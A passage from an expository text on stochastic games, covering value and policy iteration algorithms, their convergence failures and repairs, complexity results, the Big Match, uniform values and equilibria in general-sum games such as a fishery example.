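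This simplification works with any number of states. If only player 1 affects the transitions, player 2's strategy y holds player 1 to V when, for every state s and action a,

Σ y(b|s) r(s,a,b) + γ Σ P(s'|s,a) V(s') ≤ V(s).

Here y(b|s) is the probability that player 2 chooses b in s. No term multiplies an unknown probability by an unknown value, so one linear program finds the values of all states and an optimal strategy for player 2. The dual program gives an optimal strategy for player 1. Rational solutions also exist when at most one player has more than one action in each state, and when the player who controls the transitions varies from state to state. In the general case, P also depends on b, so the program again multiplies unknown probabilities by unknown values. Vrieze shows that every local minimum of this nonlinear program is a global minimum and gives the value of the game, which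 amounts to a second proof of Shapley's theorem.

### Value iteration

Applying T repeatedly, as in step 3 of the proof, is called value iteration. In the example, starting from 0, it gives 0.5, 0.5556, 0.5610 and 0.5615. When the starting guess is zero, the k-th result is also the value of a game that stops after k stages.

After k rounds, the error is at most γ^k times the error of the starting guess. If the starting guess is zero, this gives the same bound as cutting off a discounted sum after k stages.

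The bound often overstates the error. In the example, it guarantees that the error falls by at least half each round, but near the solution each round reduces the error to about a tenth of its previous size. The continuation value matters only if both players show heads, which has a probability of 0.438² ≈ 0.19, so each round multiplies an error in v by about 0.5 × 0.19 ≈ 0.096.

A practical stopping rule uses the latest changes instead of the unknown starting error. Let d_min and d_max be the smallest and largest changes in any state during round k. Vrieze gives the bounds

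V_k(s) + γ d_min/(1−γ) ≤ V*(s) ≤ V_k(s) + γ d_max/(1−γ).

In round 4 of the example, the guess for the running game rises by 0.0005 and the value of the finished game stays at 0, so v lies between 0.5615 and 0.5620.

A good estimate of the values also gives good strategies. The residual of an estimate V is ‖TV−V‖, the largest change that one more round would make. Badger, Huang and Petrik (2026) show in *Convergence of Fast Policy Iteration in Markov Games and Robust MDPs* that if both players use strategies that are optimal in the auxiliary games at V, neither can gain more than 2γ/(1−γ) times the residual by deviating. At γ = 0.99 this factor is 198, so guaranteeing a gain of at most 0.01 requires a residual of about 0.00005.

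Value iteration requires the payoffs and transition probabilities in advance. Littman's minimax-Q, a learning algorithm, makes similar updates from experience instead.

### Policy iteration with one or two players held fixed

Raghavan notes that value iteration wastes information because each round produces optimal strategies for the auxiliary games, but the next round uses only the games' values. For one-player problems, Ronald Howard's policy iteration (1960) uses the strategies too. It computes the exact value of following the current strategy forever, switches to the best action in each state given those values, and repeats. The values never fall and there are finitely many deterministic strategies, so the process ends at an optimal one.

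In a game, there are two strategies to evaluate, and researchers have tried two ways of doing it.

Alan Hoffman and Richard Karp (1966) hold only player 2's strategy fixed:

1. Given the current guess V, find an optimal mixed action for player 2 in every auxiliary game.
2. Let player 2 use these actions forever, and compute player 1's best reply by solving a Markov decision process.
3. Use the values of that best reply as the next guess.

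After the first round, the guesses never rise. Each guess is the most that player 1 can earn against a particular strategy of player 2. Player 2's next strategy holds player 1 to at most that guess in every auxiliary game and therefore, by the cancelling sum, in the whole game. The guesses approach the value from above, and each comes with a strategy for player 2 that keeps player 1 from earning more than the guess.

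Hoffman and Karp's method has to solve a whole Markov decision process in every round, and the number of rounds can grow as γ approaches 1. Vrieze describes a family of methods by Jan van der Wal that reduces the work per round. These methods improve an estimate of player 1's best reply a chosen number of times instead of computing it exactly. One improvement per round gives value iteration, infinitely many give Hoffman and Karp's method, and every version converges.

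Moshe Pollatschek and Benjamin Avi-Itzhak (1969) hold both players' strategies fixed. They find optimal mixed actions for both players in every auxiliary game, compute what this pair of strategies is worth if both players follow it forever, and use the result as the next guess. This requires only a system of linear equations, with one equation per state. Starting from 0, the three methods give these guesses for the matching game, whose value is 0.561553:

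| Round | Value iteration | Hoffman and Karp | Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500000 | 0.666667 | 0.571429 |
| 2 | 0.555556 | 0.571429 | 0.561555 |
| 3 | 0.560976 | 0.562500 | 0.561553 |
| 4 | 0.561497 | 0.561644 | 0.561553 |

Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method is so fast here because it is Newton's method applied to the equation TV − V = 0. Newton's method replaces a curve with its tangent, solves the simpler equation and repeats. Close to a solution, each round roughly doubles the number of correct digits. Raghavan reports that Michèle Breton found a similar advantage on random games with 15 states and 15 actions per state, where the method was the fastest whenever it converged.

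### How holding both players fixed can fail

It does not always converge. Ren, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Smoothing Policy Iteration for Zero-sum Markov Games*, give a small example, shown here with the signs reversed so that player 1 is the one who maximises. At γ = 0.75, the payoffs to player 1 and the chances that play continues are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3, continues for certain | 6, continues with probability 1/3 |
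| **Bottom** | 2, continues for certain | 1, continues for certain |

The true value is 8, with player 1 choosing Top and player 2 choosing Right. Starting from 0, the method runs as follows:

1. At a guess of 0, the optimal pair in the auxiliary game is Top and Left. Followed forever, it pays 3 per stage and is worth 3/(1−0.75) = 12.
2. At a guess of 12, the auxiliary game has entries 12 and 9 in the top row and 11 and 10 in the bottom row. The optimal pair is Bottom and Right, which pays 1 per stage and is worth 4.
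3. At a guess of 4, the entries are 6 and 7 in the top row and 5 and 4 in the bottom row. The optimal pair is Top and Left again, worth 12.

The guesses then alternate between 12 and 4 forever. In a one-player problem, every change of strategy raises the values, so they can't return to an earlier level. Here, player 1's changes raise the value while player 2's lower it, and each player's new action is a good reply only at the old guess. Hoffman and Karp's method lets player 1 respond properly to player 2's new action before the next guess. In this game it gives 12 and then 8, the true value.

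Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak proved that the method converges only under a strong condition. In every state, the differences between the largest and smallest probabilities that the players' actions can give to each possible next state must add up to at most (1−γ)/γ. At γ = 0.9 this limit is about 0.11, so the condition holds only if the players have very little influence on the next state. The method also converges in every game with γ below 1/3, because each round then multiplies the error by at most 2γ/(1−γ), which is less than 1.

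Researchers have repeatedly believed that the method, or a small modification of it, always works. Vrieze recounts that Rao, Chandrasekaran and Nair published a proof for the original version in 1973, and that van der Wal found a counterexample showing that the proof could not be repaired. Researchers usually cite van der Wal's *Discounted Markov games* (1978) for this failure. Winnicki and Srikant still described it as an open question whether the method converges for a broad class of models in *A New Policy Iteration Algorithm for Reinforcement Learning in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2023).

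### The Filar–Tolwinski method and its repair

In 1991, Jerzy Filar and Boleslaw Tolwinski proposed a modification of Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method. It moves in the same direction but shortens the step until the sum of the squares of (TV)(s) − V(s) over all states falls by a sufficient amount. This sum is zero only at V*. Because it falls every round, the method can't cycle. Filar and Tolwinski concluded that the method always converges.

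Their proof assumes that a short enough step always lowers the sum. Pérolat and colleagues noticed this gap in 2016 but suspected that the method worked anyway. Badger and colleagues showed that it can fail, using a game with three states and γ = 0.6 in which only player 2 has a choice. In the starting state, player 1 receives −√2/2 (about −0.71), and player 2 decides whether the game moves to a High or a Low state. The game never leaves either state, and player 1 receives 0.5 at every stage in High and −0.5 at every stage in Low, so player 2 should choose Low.

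If the guess is zero in every state, High and Low look equally good for player 2, and the algorithm may select High. If it does, a full step would raise the guess for High to 1.25 and lower the guess for Low to −1.25. But any step in this direction, however small, makes Low the better choice for player 2 and increases the error in the starting state. For a fraction α of the full step, the sum of squares changes by about 0.12α + 1.13α², which is positive however small α is, so the algorithm shortens the step forever and never completes its first round.

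An algorithm that broke the tie the other way would solve this game in one step, so the example depends on an unlucky choice. Badger and colleagues suggest that in other games the method may approach such a point in ever shorter steps, without an exact tie at the start, but they don't construct such a game. They do show that the method fails on a similar game at γ = 0.8 from the starting values that Filar and Tolwinski's theorem prescribes, so the failure is not limited to a starting guess of zero.

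Their repair, residual conditioned policy iteration, keeps Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's fast step, which evaluates both players' strategies exactly each round, but then checks the new guess. The algorithm keeps the new guess if its residual is at most γ times the old guess's residual. Otherwise it either improves the new guess with a limited number of value iteration rounds, or discards it and applies T once to the old guess. The residual therefore shrinks by at least the factor γ every round, which guarantees convergence and gives the same worst-case bound as value iteration.

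In the game where the estimates cycle between 12 and 4, the simplest version of this algorithm accepts 12 because the residual falls from 3 to 2. It rejects 4 because the residual would still be 2, and takes an ordinary value iteration step from 12 to 10 instead. It then reaches the true value of 8 within two more rounds.

In the longer 2025 version of the paper, Badger and colleagues report median running times on random zero-sum games and on inventory problems. In the inventory problems, the opponent is an imagined adversary who picks the worst transition probabilities within a given range:

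| Method | Games with 20–100 states | Games with 200–1,000 states | Inventory problems with 40–200 states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration | 3.4 s | 253 s | 23,630 s |
| Hoffman and Karp | 0.5 s | not reported | not reported |
| Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | 87 s |
| Filar and Tolwinski | 0.3 s | 2.4 s | 87 s |
| Residual conditioned policy iteration | 0.3 s | 2.3 s | 85–88 s |

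The repaired method is about 110 times as fast as value iteration on the larger games, and on the inventory problems it takes a minute and a half instead of six and a half hours. It is no faster than the two methods without a valid guarantee. Its advantage over them is reliability, which matters in practice because Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method got stuck in cycles in the inventory tests.

The speed-up depends on the problem. In a gambling problem where a reward at the end affects earlier states only one round at a time, exact evaluation helped much less, and the repaired method was only about twice as fast as value iteration.

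## What happens as the discount factor approaches one

The contraction argument guarantees only that each round of value iteration multiplies the error by at most γ. One more decimal digit of accuracy can therefore take ln 10/ln(1/γ) rounds, or roughly 2.3/(1−γ). That is about 230 rounds at γ = 0.99 and 2,300 at γ = 0.999. Value iteration is this slow in some games, such as one where a player with no choices earns 1 at every stage.

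An algorithm is polynomial if its running time is at most a fixed power of the length of its input. Value iteration is not polynomial. For example, the discount factor 1 − 2^−50 takes about 50 binary digits to write, but value iteration can then need 2.6 × 10^15 rounds for each decimal digit of accuracy.

Discount factors this close to one matter because an obvious way to solve a game without discounting is to add a very slight discount and solve that game instead. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) cites a proof by Boros and colleagues that γ may have to be exponentially close to one for this to work, even with one player and a single position where chance decides the next move.

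### Games in which the players take turns

In 1992 the computer scientist Anne Condon studied simple stochastic games, in which a token moves between positions. At each position, player 1, player 2 or a coin toss decides where it goes next. Player 1 wants the token to reach a target, and player 2 wants to prevent that. Because the players never move at the same time, neither needs to randomise, and an optimal strategy is a list with one move per position.

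In Condon's games, there is a short proof of whether player 1 can reach the target with probability at least 1/2, whichever answer is correct. If player 1 can, an optimal strategy for player 1 proves it, because a linear program can compute player 2's best reply. If not, an optimal strategy for player 2 proves that in the same way. The problem therefore belongs to NP ∩ coNP, the class of problems with short proofs for both answers. Several problems in this class, such as testing whether a number is prime, turned out to have polynomial-time algorithms, but for more than thirty years nobody found one for Condon's games.

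A polynomial-time algorithm for simple stochastic games would also solve games that look harder. Gurvich and Miltersen (2008), in *On the computational complexity of solving stochastic mean-payoff games*, proved that simple stochastic games are equivalent, up to polynomial extra work, to mean-payoff games, which are turn-based games where the players care about the long-run average payoff per stage. Andersson and Miltersen extended the equivalence to turn-based discounted games in which γ is part of the input.

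Turn-based games are easier to solve if γ is fixed in advance. Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick proved in 2013 that a turn-based version of Hoffman and Karp's method then needs only polynomially many steps, however large the payoffs are. But Lu and colleagues point out that the bound depends on 1/(1−γ), so it has the same weakness as value iteration when γ isn't fixed.

Without that restriction, researchers had only subexponential algorithms until the autumn of 2026. These are faster than exponential algorithms but still far from polynomial. In July 2026, *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) tightened the running-time bound for a randomized algorithm. Feodorov and Haslebacher found the first deterministic one earlier in 2026, according to *A Decomposition Theorem and a Simple Algorithm for Contraction Fixed Points* (Chen, Li and Yannakakis, 2026).

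### The algorithms of autumn 2026

In October, Soleymani and Farina (2026), in *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions*, gave a much faster method that works for any contraction of the kind Shapley used. Suppose all normalised values lie between 0 and 1. The unknown V* is then a point in a cube with one dimension per state, and the algorithm shrinks the cube around it:

1. **Cutting.** In each state, the algorithm cuts an eighth off one end of the current interval. The true value can't be close to both ends, so at least one of them is safe to cut. After cutting in every state, the cube is 7/8 as wide and still contains V*.
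2. **Halving.** To find a safe end, the algorithm splits the states into two halves. It holds the guesses for one half at the middle of their intervals, solves for the other half as a smaller problem of the same kind, and then swaps the halves. Either the combined answer is already nearly a fixed point, or it shows which ends are safe to cut. This second kind of evidence is reliable only if the true value is extremely close to an end, within a margin proportional to 1−γ.
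3. **Voting.** To widen that margin, the algorithm repeats the halving step on a series of altered boxes and takes a majority vote. It borrows this technique from boosting, a machine-learning method that combines many weak classifiers into a strong one.

Each decimal digit of accuracy takes about 17 cuts at any γ, although each cut requires a lot of work. For d states and an error of ε, the total is at most log(1/((1−γ)ε)) raised to a constant times log² d. This bound depends on γ only through the logarithm of 1/(1−γ). In the example above, 1/(1−γ) is 10^15, and its base-2 logarithm is about 50.

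This running time is quasipolynomial, meaning that its exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input length. For an input of length n = 1,000, the quasipolynomial n^(log₂ n) is about 10^30, compared with 10^301 for 2^n. The result matters because it rules out exponential growth in the worst case. It is little help in choosing a method for a real problem, since both running times are impractical.

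An unreleased OpenAI model reached similar bounds at the same time by a different method. On 7 October, Fortnow (2026) reported in *Open No More* that OpenAI had released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by the model the night before. The catalogue, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), includes a group on quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Lu and colleagues, one of these algorithms finds every position with a nonnegative long-run value in a turn-based stochastic game of input length L, in 2^(O(log² L)) operations. Soleymani and Farina explain that OpenAI's algorithms use the fact that raising a guess for one state never lowers the result in another. Their own method doesn't need this property, so it applies to more problems.

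Lu and colleagues found a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based games with a fixed number k of random positions. It takes N^(O(2^k)) operations for a game of size N, whatever the sizes of the payoffs and probabilities. The exponent is constant when k is zero but can double each time k increases by one, so the algorithm is useful only for games with very few random positions.

Lu and colleagues first solve discounted games without random positions, using an amount of computation that doesn't depend on the discount factor γ. The algorithm keeps a strategy for each player and computes what each strategy guarantees, which bounds the value from below and above. It then changes both strategies at once, but only where the change improves the old guarantee, and every round halves the largest gap between the bounds. Pollatschek and Avi-Itzhak's method lacks such a safeguard and can cycle. Lu and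 colleagues then handle random positions one at a time, replacing each with an end point of unknown value x and finding the x that is consistent with the rest of the game. Finally, they choose γ close enough to one that the discounted solution is also optimal for the long-run average.

By the end of the month, there was a polynomial algorithm without a limit on random positions. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026), a post of 28 November, lists it as an algorithm for finding the optimal strategy in a zero-sum stochastic game with perfect information, where players take turns and know everything that has happened so far. Because of the equivalences above, a polynomial algorithm for any of the turn-based versions (reaching a target, discounted payoffs or long-run averages) answers Condon's question. The result is so new that *The Computational Complexity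 of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026), from the same month, still calls the question a major open problem.

Most games in Shapley's model have simultaneous moves, so they are not games of perfect information. Soleymani and Farina's algorithm approximates the discounted values of these games in quasipolynomial time. The exact values can be irrational, so no algorithm can always output them as fractions.

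### The Big Match

Even when a game's values are easy to compute, its optimal strategies can converge to a poor one as γ approaches 1. David Gillette introduced the standard example, later called the Big Match, in 1957. Two players show heads or tails at every stage. Player 1 earns 1 if the choices match and 0 if they don't. Play continues as long as player 1 shows heads, but the first time player 1 shows tails, that stage's payoff repeats forever.

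With normalised payoffs and a value of v while play continues, the auxiliary game is:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1 − γ + γv | γv |
| **Tails** | 0 | 1 |

Let p be the probability that player 1 shows tails. Player 1 expects (1−p)(1−γ+γv) if player 2 shows heads and p + (1−p)γv if player 2 shows tails. These are equal when p = (1−p)(1−γ), so

p = (1−γ)/(2−γ).

Setting either payoff equal to v then gives v = 1/2 for every γ. Player 2 guarantees the same value by showing each side half the time.

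The value doesn't change as the players become more patient, but player 1's optimal strategy does. The chance of showing tails is 9.1% at γ = 0.9, 0.99% at γ = 0.99 and 0.01% at γ = 0.9999. In the limit, player 1 never shows tails. This limiting strategy guarantees player 1 nothing, because it earns nothing if player 2 always shows tails.

Using the strategy for a slightly lower γ doesn't work either. Suppose player 1 plays the optimal strategy for γ = 0.99, the true discount factor is 0.9999, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 earns 1 a stage for about a hundred stages on average, then shows tails against heads and earns 0 forever. At γ = 0.9999 a hundred stages carry little weight, so the normalised payoff is 0.0099 instead of 0.5.

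Player 1 can't fix this by letting p depend on the stage number. If player 2 knows the rule, player 2 can show heads until the chance that player 1 will ever show tails has fallen below 1%, and show tails from then on. If player 1 shows tails while player 2 is still showing heads, the payoff is 0 forever. If not, player 1 almost certainly shows heads against tails for the rest of the game. Either way, the long-run average is almost always 0.

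In 1968 David Blackwell and Thomas Ferguson found strategies that work, in which player 1 responds to player 2's past choices. Let k be the number of heads player 2 has shown minus the number of tails, and let N be a whole number chosen in advance. At each stage, player 1 shows tails with probability 1/(N+1+k)². With N = 9, this probability is 1/100 at the start, 1/25 when player 2 has shown five more tails than heads, and 1/400 when player 2 has shown ten more heads than tails.

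When k is high, player 1 has been earning well and so takes less risk of ending the game at 0. When k is low, player 2 has been showing a lot of tails, so it is a good time to try to catch one. This strategy guarantees a long-run average of N/(2(N+1)), which is 0.45 for N = 9 and 0.495 for N = 99. By choosing a large enough N, player 1 can guarantee an average as close to 1/2 as desired, though no strategy guarantees exactly 1/2.

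### One strategy for all patient players

Truman Bewley and Elon Kohlberg proved in 1976 that the normalised values of every zero-sum game with finitely many states and actions converge as γ approaches 1. The average payoffs of finite games converge to the same limit as the games get longer. Their algebraic proof uses the fact that the conditions defining the values are polynomial equations and inequalities in γ, the values and the players' probabilities. A bounded solution of such a system can't keep oscillating as γ approaches 1, so it converges.

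Convergence can be slow, because the values can depend on fractional powers of 1−γ. Change the Big Match so that play also stops, with a payoff of 0 forever, when player 1 shows heads and player 2 shows tails. The upper right entry of the table becomes 0, and the value is

v = √(1−γ)/(1+√(1−γ)).

It tends to 0, but it is still 0.091 at γ = 0.99 and 0.0099 at γ = 0.9999.

The limit of the values doesn't by itself give a player a strategy, as the Big Match shows. In 1981, Jean-François Mertens and Abraham Neyman proved that for every ε above zero, each player has a single strategy that secures the limit value to within ε for every γ close enough to one and in every sufficiently long finite game. A limit with this property is called a uniform value.

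Their strategy generalises Blackwell and Ferguson's. At each stage, the player imagines a discount factor γ and uses the stationary strategy that would be optimal for it. The player raises γ after good payoffs and lowers it after bad ones. In the Big Match, showing tails with probability 1/25 is optimal at γ ≈ 0.958, 1/100 at γ ≈ 0.990, and 1/400 at γ ≈ 0.997, so when player 1 changes this probability, they are in effect changing γ.

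Shapley proved that a player who knows γ gains nothing from memory in a zero-sum game, but a player who doesn't know γ exactly may need it. In *Robust Optimization in Stochastic Games*, Neyman (2026) considers players who weight stages by any sequence that never increases and sums to 1, which includes normalised discounting. For every ε, nearby sequences share a strategy that is within ε of optimal for all of them, but in games like the Big Match that strategy has to depend on history. If play so far has gone well under one set of weights, the player can use the remaining stages to protect the payoff under the others. Neyman has in mind groups such as governments, whose members disagree about how much the future should count.

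In some classes of games, strategies without memory of past play are enough. One-player problems have a single stationary strategy that is exactly optimal for every γ close enough to one. Neyman shows that strategies based only on the state and the stage number can handle uncertain weights in turn-based games and in games that keep returning to every state whatever the players do.

### A formula for the limit value

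Bewley and Kohlberg's proof shows that the limit exists, but not how to calculate it directly. In 2019 Attia and Oliu-Barton gave a formula that replaces the system of auxiliary games with a single matrix game.

Suppose players 1 and 2 use deterministic stationary strategies i and j. The normalised payoff from a given starting state then solves a system of linear equations, so it is a ratio of two determinants, N(i,j)/D(i,j), with D(i,j) positive. For any number z, the entries N(i,j) − zD(i,j) form a matrix with one row for each such strategy of player 1 and one column for each of player 2's. The value of the stochastic game from that starting state is the only z at which the game with this payoff matrix has value 0.

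In the Big Match each player has two deterministic stationary strategies. After division by a common positive factor, the matrix is:

| | Always heads | Always tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Always heads** | (1−γ)(1−z) | −(1−γ)z |
| **Always tails** | −z | 1−z |

Its value is (1−γ)(1−2z)/(2−γ), which is 0 exactly when z = 1/2.

As γ approaches 1, this expression tends to 0 for every z, so its limit cannot identify the right z. Attia and Oliu-Barton therefore divide by a power of 1−γ before taking the limit. In the example, this gives 1−2z, which is positive when z is below the limit value and negative when z is above it. The same sign test works in every finite zero-sum game, so one can find the limit value by repeatedly halving an interval of candidates. However, the matrix can be very large. For a game with 20 states and two actions per player in each state, it has about a million rows and as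 many columns.

### How hard long-run values are to compute with simultaneous moves

The algorithms for discounted games are hard to apply to long-run averages when players move simultaneously. Asadi and Chatterjee explain that approximating the long-run value by a discounted one can require a γ that is doubly exponentially close to one, with 1/(1−γ) roughly 2^(2^n). The logarithm of 1/(1−γ) is then exponential in n, so Soleymani and Farina's bound is no longer quasipolynomial.

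Condon's short proofs also fail when players move simultaneously. In games where a player tries to reach a target, a nearly optimal stationary strategy may need probabilities so small that writing them out takes exponential space. In games with long-run average payoffs, a nearly optimal strategy may need infinite memory. Asadi and Chatterjee nevertheless found short proofs that don't write out the strategy. They show that deciding whether a long-run value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is in NP ∩ coNP, the same class in which Condon placed turn-based games in 1992.

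Deciding whether the value is at least a given number, with no margin for error, looks harder. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that it is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can give that number exponentially many digits, so computing it directly takes too long.

Long-run values are also less useful than discounted values for finding a good strategy. Suppose a player can stay in state A and earn 0, or move to state B and earn 1 a stage forever. The long-run value is 1 in both states, so staying in A for another stage seems harmless, but a player who always stays earns 0. With discounting, B is worth more than A, so the player should clearly move. *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them* (2026) reports that, in general, knowing the long-run values does not make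 it much easier to find the strategies.

### Equilibria between very patient players

In general-sum games, the counterpart of the uniform value is the uniform equilibrium payoff. A list of normalised payoffs, one for each player, is a uniform equilibrium payoff if for every ε above zero there are strategies that give each player within ε of the listed payoff and under which no player can gain more than ε by deviating. The same strategies must meet both conditions for every γ close enough to one and in every long enough finite game.

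In the fishery game, permanent restraint is an equilibrium for every γ from 4/7 upward and gives each fleet a normalised payoff of 3. It is also nearly an equilibrium in a long game of T years, because a fleet can gain at most 2 in total by abandoning restraint in the last year, or 2/T a year, which becomes negligible as T grows.

Nicolas Vieille proved in 2000 that every two-player stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a uniform equilibrium payoff. Three players can already cause trouble that two players don't. János Flesch, Frank Thuijsman and Koos Vrieze showed this in 1997 with a game in which each player either waits or quits. Everyone earns 0 while all three wait. Once somebody quits, the following payoffs repeat forever:

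| Who quits | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Player 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 1 and 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Players 3 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If γ is close to one, there is a stationary equilibrium in which each player quits with a probability of about 1−γ and expects a payoff of about 1. As in the Big Match, this probability goes to zero as γ approaches one. If the players still quit with the same small probability but care only about the long-run average, each is equally likely to quit first and so expects (1+3+0)/3 = 4/3. A player who never quits expects (0+3)/2 = 3/2, so everyone would rather wait. But if they all wait, they all earn 0. Flesch, Thuijsman and Vrieze proved that no stationary strategies come close to an equilibrium in this game under the long-run average.

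The players can solve the problem by taking turns. Player 1 quits with probability 1/2 at the first stage while the others wait, player 2 does the same at the second stage and player 3 at the third, and then the cycle repeats. The expected payoffs are 1, 2 and 1 for players 1, 2 and 3. Player 1 gets 1 by quitting at the first stage and also expects 1 by waiting, because player 1 then moves to last in the order, the position that gave player 3 an expected payoff of 1 at the start. If they quit at the first stage, player 2 would get only 1/2 and player 3 would get 1, so neither gains by quitting out of turn.

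Thuijsman and Raghavan proved in 1997 that turn-based games have a uniform equilibrium payoff. Solan proved the same in 1999 for every three-player game in which play can leave only one state. It was still unknown in November 2026 whether every finite stochastic game with three or more players has such a payoff. Neyman calls this a foundational problem of game theory.

Progress continues on special cases such as stopping games, in which the players decide at each stage whether to end the game, and their payoffs depend on who ends it and when. *Multiplayer Stopping Games with a Conditionally Atomless Filtration* (2026) proves that every three-player stopping game has an approximate equilibrium. It proves the same for more than three players, provided that each stage brings new information as fine-grained as a random number between 0 and 1.

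Every finite stochastic game, with any number of players, has approximate equilibria if a mediator outside the game can send each player a private recommendation at every stage. Players follow the recommendations only if it is in their interest. Neyman shows that the recommendations can be chosen to change gradually as the players' weights on the future change, so a small mistake about a player's patience does little harm.

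## Why general-sum games have no single value to compute

The open question about three or more very patient players does not arise when γ is fixed below 1. Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every discounted stochastic game with finitely many players, states and actions has a stationary equilibrium. Unlike the zero-sum games in Shapley's theorem, these games can have several equilibria with different values, and the proofs give no efficient way to compute any of them.

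### Existence without a contraction

Shapley's proof finds a fixed point among values. Sorin gives a short proof of the general-sum theorem that finds one among strategies instead:

1. Take any stationary strategies x, one for each player, and compute the values they produce. These values change continuously with x.
2. Use them as the continuation values in the auxiliary game at every state.
3. Let T(x) be the set of all strategy combinations in which each player's mixed action is a best reply to x in every auxiliary game. This set is never empty. It is also convex, because any mixture of best replies is a best reply.
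4. Since the values change continuously, a limit of best replies is a best reply to the limit. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then guarantees that some x belongs to its own set T(x).
5. At this x, every player already uses a best reply in auxiliary games whose continuation values come from x itself. These are the two conditions for a stationary equilibrium.

*On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Mguni and colleagues, 2021) proves the same theorem with a function that Nash used for one-shot games. The function shifts each player's probabilities towards actions that would earn more than the current strategy, so it leaves the strategies unchanged only if no such action exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the function leaves at least one combination of strategies unchanged.

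Unlike Shapley's contraction argument, neither theorem rules out further fixed points or gives a way to reach one.

Sorin extends the result to a countably infinite set of states, but it can fail when the state is a continuous quantity, such as the exact size of a fish stock. According to Page (2016), *Stationary Markov Equilibria for Approximable Discounted Stochastic Games*, this question was open from 1976 until John Levy published a counterexample in 2013. Many such games still have a stationary equilibrium, including Levhari and Mirman's fish war. An equilibrium is also guaranteed if the players all see a random signal before each stage, because they can use it to alternate between several equilibria of an auxiliary game.

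### Three values for the same stock

At γ = 0.8 the fishery game has exactly three stationary equilibria. A healthy stock is worth 15 to each fleet if both always restrain, 1 if both always take, and 3.75 if both restrain with probability 1/2.

Suppose both fleets expect a healthy stock next year to be worth 15. The auxiliary game is then:

| | Restrain | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 15, 15 | 6, 11 |
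| **Take** | 11, 6 | 1, 1 |

Restraining is better against either action, so both fleets restrain and each does get 15. If they expect a healthy stock to be worth 1, the game becomes:

| | Restrain | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3.8, 3.8 | 0.4, 5.4 |
| **Take** | 5.4, 0.4 | 1, 1 |

Now taking is better against either action, and each fleet gets 1. Both expectations are self-fulfilling. With an expected value of 3.75, the game is:

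| | Restrain | Take |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 6, 6 | 1.5, 6.5 |
| **Take** | 6.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

Against a rival that restrains half the time, both actions earn 3.75, so it is an equilibrium for both fleets to randomise this way, and their payoffs match the expected value. This auxiliary game has two more equilibria, in which one fleet takes and earns 6.5 while the other restrains and earns 1.5. These payoffs don't match the expected 3.75, so these two are not stationary equilibria of the whole game.

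All three kinds of stationary equilibrium exist at every γ above 4/7, the threshold for restraint without threats.

In a general-sum game, strategies from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. In a zero-sum game, any optimal strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal strategy for the other. In the fishery game, suppose fleet 1 computes the equilibrium worth 15 and restrains, while fleet 2 computes the one worth 1 and takes. Fleet 1 then earns nothing and fleet 2 earns 8.33, even though each fleet computed an equilibrium correctly.

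### Value iteration ends where its starting guess sends it

We can try to extend value iteration to general-sum games by replacing the value of each auxiliary game with the payoffs of one of its equilibria. In the fishery game at γ = 0.8, whatever the rival does, restraint is better when the guessed value is above 5 and taking is better when it is below 2.5. Between 2.5 and 5, the auxiliary game has three equilibria with different payoffs, so the update isn't well defined until we add a rule for choosing among them.

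| Starting guess for both fleets | Equilibrium chosen when there are several | Values in later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | No choice needed | 7.8, 9.24, … rising to 15 |
| 2 | No choice needed | 1 from the first round on |
| 3.8 | Both randomise | 3.87, 4.04, 4.46, 5.54, … rising to 15 |
| 3.7 | Both randomise | 3.63, 3.47, 3.08, 2.21, then 1 |
| 3 | Fleet 1 takes, fleet 2 restrains | One fleet near 5.95 and the other near 2.38, swapping every round |

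The update is not a contraction. One round turns guesses of 2.4 and 5.1, which are 2.7 apart, into 1 and 7.08, which are 6.08 apart. Near the equilibrium value of 3.75, each round multiplies a guess's distance from that value by about 2.4, so value iteration finds the randomised equilibrium only if it starts exactly there.

### Cyclic equilibria

The swapping values in the last row also describe an equilibrium, though not a stationary one. Suppose fleet 1 takes in odd years and fleet 2 in even years, and each restrains when it is the other's turn. The fleet taking this year will restrain next year, so a surviving stock is worth only 2.38 to it. This is below 2.5, so it prefers to take. The other fleet will take next year, so a surviving stock is worth 5.95 to it. This is above 5, so it prefers to restrain.

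*Cyclic Equilibria in Markov Games* (Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman, 2005) introduced the term "cyclic equilibrium" for a plan in which the players repeat a fixed sequence of stationary strategies and no one gains by deviating at any point in the cycle. The players need a shared clock, but they don't react to each other's past behaviour as they would with a trigger strategy.

Their main example has two states and γ = 3/4. Only player 1 acts in state 1 and only player 2 acts in state 2:

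| State | Action | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (player 1 acts) | Keep | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 (player 1 acts) | Send | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 acts) | Keep | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 (player 2 acts) | Send | 0 | 0 | 1 |

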